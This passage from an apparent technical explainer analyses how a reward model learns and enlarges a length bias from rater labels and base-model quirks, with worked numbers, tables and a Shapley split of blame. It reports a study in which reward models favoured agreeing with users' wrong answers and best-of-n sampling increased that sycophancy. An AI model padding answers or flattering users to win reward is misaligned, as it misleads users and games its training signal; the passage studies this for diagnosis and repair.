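| Repeat pairs with a longer wrong answer | 51% agreement, usual choice correct | 53% agreement, usual choice wrong | Same as for bias |
| Pad a correct answer | Neither raters nor model prefer padding | Raters pick padding 82% of the time, model nearly always | Raters pick padding half the time or less, model nearly always |
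| Train with new seeds | Similar spread on all pairs, smaller with more labels | All models favour length | Models often disagree about padding |
| Train on another base model | No consistent change | Preference for length stays | Preference for length may change |

The length term separates noise from the other two faults. The tests of pointing out the error and padding a correct answer then help to separate bias from misspecification. The last two entries for misspecification are the least certain, because if no available model can recognise detail, every seed and every base model may rely on length instead, and the results will look like rater bias.

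### A bias that the reward model enlarges

Suppose instead that the raters have only a slight bias and pick the padded version 60% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.4. The reward model gives padded versions an average bonus of 1.2, three times the raters' log odds and equivalent to picking the padded version 77% of the time. Its bonus for correct answers matches the labels, so the larger padding bonus doesn't come from stretching all its scores.

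Even a reward model that copied the raters faithfully would have a skew near 100%, so the company has to compare the model's score gap with the raters' log odds. It has to average those log odds rather than their picks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average log odds between two kinds of response determine which kind the learned reward favours.

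The two averages can point in opposite directions. If raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they pick it 54% of the time overall. But the average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model will favour shorter answers on average.

The main analysis by Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, so the labels are the only possible source of bias. They also give a bound that allows for a poor fit. If all the preference probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the labels favour length by a log odds of 0.4, the reward model is guaranteed to favour length only if its predictions are within about 6.5 percentage points of the raters' choices on average. The company's model is off by 17 points, so even the direction of its preference could have come from something besides the labels.

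To find the cause, the company collects balanced labels from raters who show no preference for padding. It then trains reward models for each combination of labels and base model. The table shows the average bonus for padding.

| Labels | Original base model | Different base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0 |

The different base model reproduces the raters' bias accurately. The original base model adds a length bonus of 0.2 even when the labels are balanced. Together, the original labels and the original base model produce a bonus of 1.2, twice the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the original base model already represents length so prominently that a slight bias in the labels is enough for the reward model to learn to rely on it.

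Training the policy enlarges the bias again. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either version and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.25, a bonus of 0.4 makes the padded version 5 times as likely as the short one, and a bonus of 1.2 makes it about 120 times as likely. Even the small shift from 50% to 53% that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an example would make the favoured answer 1.6 times as likely as the other.

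Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect with prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored agreeing with the user higher on average than correcting them. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

### Dividing the blame

Balancing the labels would lower the bonus from 1.2 to 0.2, a drop of 83%. Changing the base model would lower it to 0.4, a drop of 67%. These drops add up to 150% because half of the bonus arises only when both faults are present, so fixing either one removes that half. The labels alone account for 0.4, the base model alone for 0.2, and the combination for the other 0.6.

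If the company needs shares that add up to 100%, it can use the Shapley value, which averages the amount each fix removes when applied first and when applied second. Balancing the labels removes 1.0 if applied first and 0.4 if applied second, for an average of 0.7, or 58% of the bonus. The base model's share is the other 42%. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally by convention, not because the experiment measured an equal split.

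The shares also depend on which outcome is measured. With the same drift penalty, the original policy gives the padded version 99% of the time. Balancing the labels reduces this to 69%, changing the base model reduces it to 83%, and doing both brings it back to 50%. On their own, the two fixes remove 61% and 32% of the 49-point excess over 50%, so the shares now add up to less than 100%.

A fault can even have a negative share. The raters in the original diagnosis pick the wrong answer 45% of the time. Without their length bias, they would do so 27% of the time. With the bias but no noise, they would pick the wrong answer whenever it was longer, which is 50% of the time. Making these raters more careful without correcting their bias would therefore produce worse labels.

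The company should therefore report the bonus for all four combinations of labels and base model, along with the spread between seeds, before it quotes any shares. Anyone choosing a repair can then see that new labels would leave a bonus of 0.2 and a new base model a bonus of 0.4, and weigh the difference against the cost of each.
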